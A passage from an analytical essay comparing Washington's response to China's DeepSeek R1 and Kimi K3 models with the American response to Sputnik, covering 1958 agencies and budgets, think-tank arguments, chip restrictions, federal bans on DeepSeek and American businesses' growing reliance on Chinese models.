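Sputnik is a better example than R1 of a capability moving Washington where words had not. A Soviet scientist announced a satellite programme in August 1955, days after the White House announced an American one. In August 1957 Moscow said it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile, but many Americans doubted it. These announcements had much less effect than the launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Soviet claims were harder to doubt once people could hear the satellite on the radio.

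Within a year, the United States had created two agencies and passed a major education law.

| American measure | Date | Days after Sputnik | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Founded 7 February 1958 | 126 | About $520 million to begin with |
| NASA, the civilian space agency | Law signed 29 July 1958; opened 1 October | 298 and 362 | About $145 million spent in fiscal year 1959, rising to $5.9 billion in 1966 |
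| National Defense Education Act | Signed 2 September 1958 | 333 | Roughly $1 billion over four years |

The American economy is now more than sixty times as large in dollar terms as it was in 1958. The same share of today's economy would be over $60 billion for the education act and more than $30 billion for ARPA's first budget. NASA's spending in 1966 was about 4.4% of the federal budget, a share that would now be around $300 billion a year.

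The government created nothing on that scale in the year after R1. Nvidia rather than the Treasury bore the cost of the main expensive measure, the H20 restriction. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts Sputnik with DeepSeek to argue that anxiety about status has not been enough to make Americans act. It suggests that Americans dislike losing first place but have decided that a contest with China isn't worth it, since their country will stay rich and secure anyway.

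That is a large conclusion to draw from one comparison. American companies were already spending heavily on AI when R1 appeared, and Stargate's backers announced their plans the next day. In 1957, by contrast, no private company could have built a space programme. With industry doing the AI research, Washington had less reason to found an agency in 2025, however worried it was.

Huw Roberts gave a simpler reason to reject the comparison in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He took a Sputnik moment to mean that China had overtaken the United States, and R1 had not put China ahead. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with more computing power. Roberts wrote shortly after R1's release, so he could explain why Washington might not respond strongly but could not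 yet know whether it would.

He described two ways a real Sputnik moment might come. Chinese researchers could succeed with a different kind of AI, such as one modelled on the brain, while American companies concentrated on larger models. Or Chinese companies could put cheap, good models to practical use faster, and Americans would realise only slowly that they had chosen the wrong path. The House committees' report of November 2026 partly resembles this slower scenario. It describes Chinese models spreading because they are cheap and useful, although many of the businesses using them are American.

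Thierer offers the clearest support for the opposite view. He called R1 a Sputnik moment, though he wanted private innovation rather than a new NASA. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) gives K3 the same label and argues against banning Chinese models, partly because developers everywhere else would keep using them. On this view, public spending is a poor measure of how seriously Americans took either model.

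Supporters of the Sputnik comparison can also argue that it is too early to judge the response to R1. NASA's budget was small in its first year and peaked only after the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit in 1961 and President Kennedy had committed the country to a moon landing. But the laws and agencies that made this growth possible existed within a year of Sputnik. In the year after R1, the laws that Congress passed included a ban on using DeepSeek at the Pentagon.

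Events after each shock help explain the difference. The Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite a month after the first, and in December 1957 an American rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of the press, giving Americans a public failure to dwell on. In 2025, OpenAI released a new reasoning model within two weeks of R1, and Nvidia's shares had already begun to recover. By February, Americans had several reasons to think they were still ahead.

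### New policy or new arguments

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy advocates often have solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. The reactions to R1 and K3 fit that description. Sacks used both models to argue for lighter regulation. Kratsios used K3 to attack distillation, and Huang responded to the proposed bans by arguing for open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* presents K3 as a reason to require safety tests for every model, American or Chinese, before it can be sold. Another Just Security article, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, recommends neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks.

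An event can change what the government does even if people use it to argue for a policy they already supported. Supporters of federal money for education had been seeking it for years before Sputnik, and the National Defense Education Act of 1958 gave them part of what they wanted because enough of their opponents stopped resisting. R1's effect can be judged the same way, by whether people who had been blocking a policy let it through.

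The capability of Chinese models mostly did not move Washington to act. Supporters of chip sales got the H20 restriction lifted after three months and helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defence law. Officials who feared regulation blocked the 2025 proposals against Chinese models. Those managing relations with Beijing held back DeepSeek's Entity List entry, and technology companies fought off sanctions after K3. Chip restrictions suddenly gained support in Congress in late 2026, but mainly because of the Nvidia scandal.

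Critics of DeepSeek won bans on government use of its software, which hardly any Americans had reason to oppose. Even the Homeland Security order of 2026 leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The AI Action Plan's support for American open-weight models is the policy that R1 is most likely to have changed rather than just publicized. That support came with very little money, however, and the House committees were still asking for a national effort to build such models when they reported in November 2026.

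By then, Chinese models had become good enough that restricting them would be expensive. Airbnb was using a customised Alibaba model in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months, though it said most of the others would be easier to replace. In January 2025, a ban on Chinese models would have inconvenienced few American businesses. The models' improvement since then has given Washington more reason to worry and American companies more reason to oppose a ban. This may partly explain why K3, a far stronger model than R1, had led to so little costly action against its maker by December 2026.
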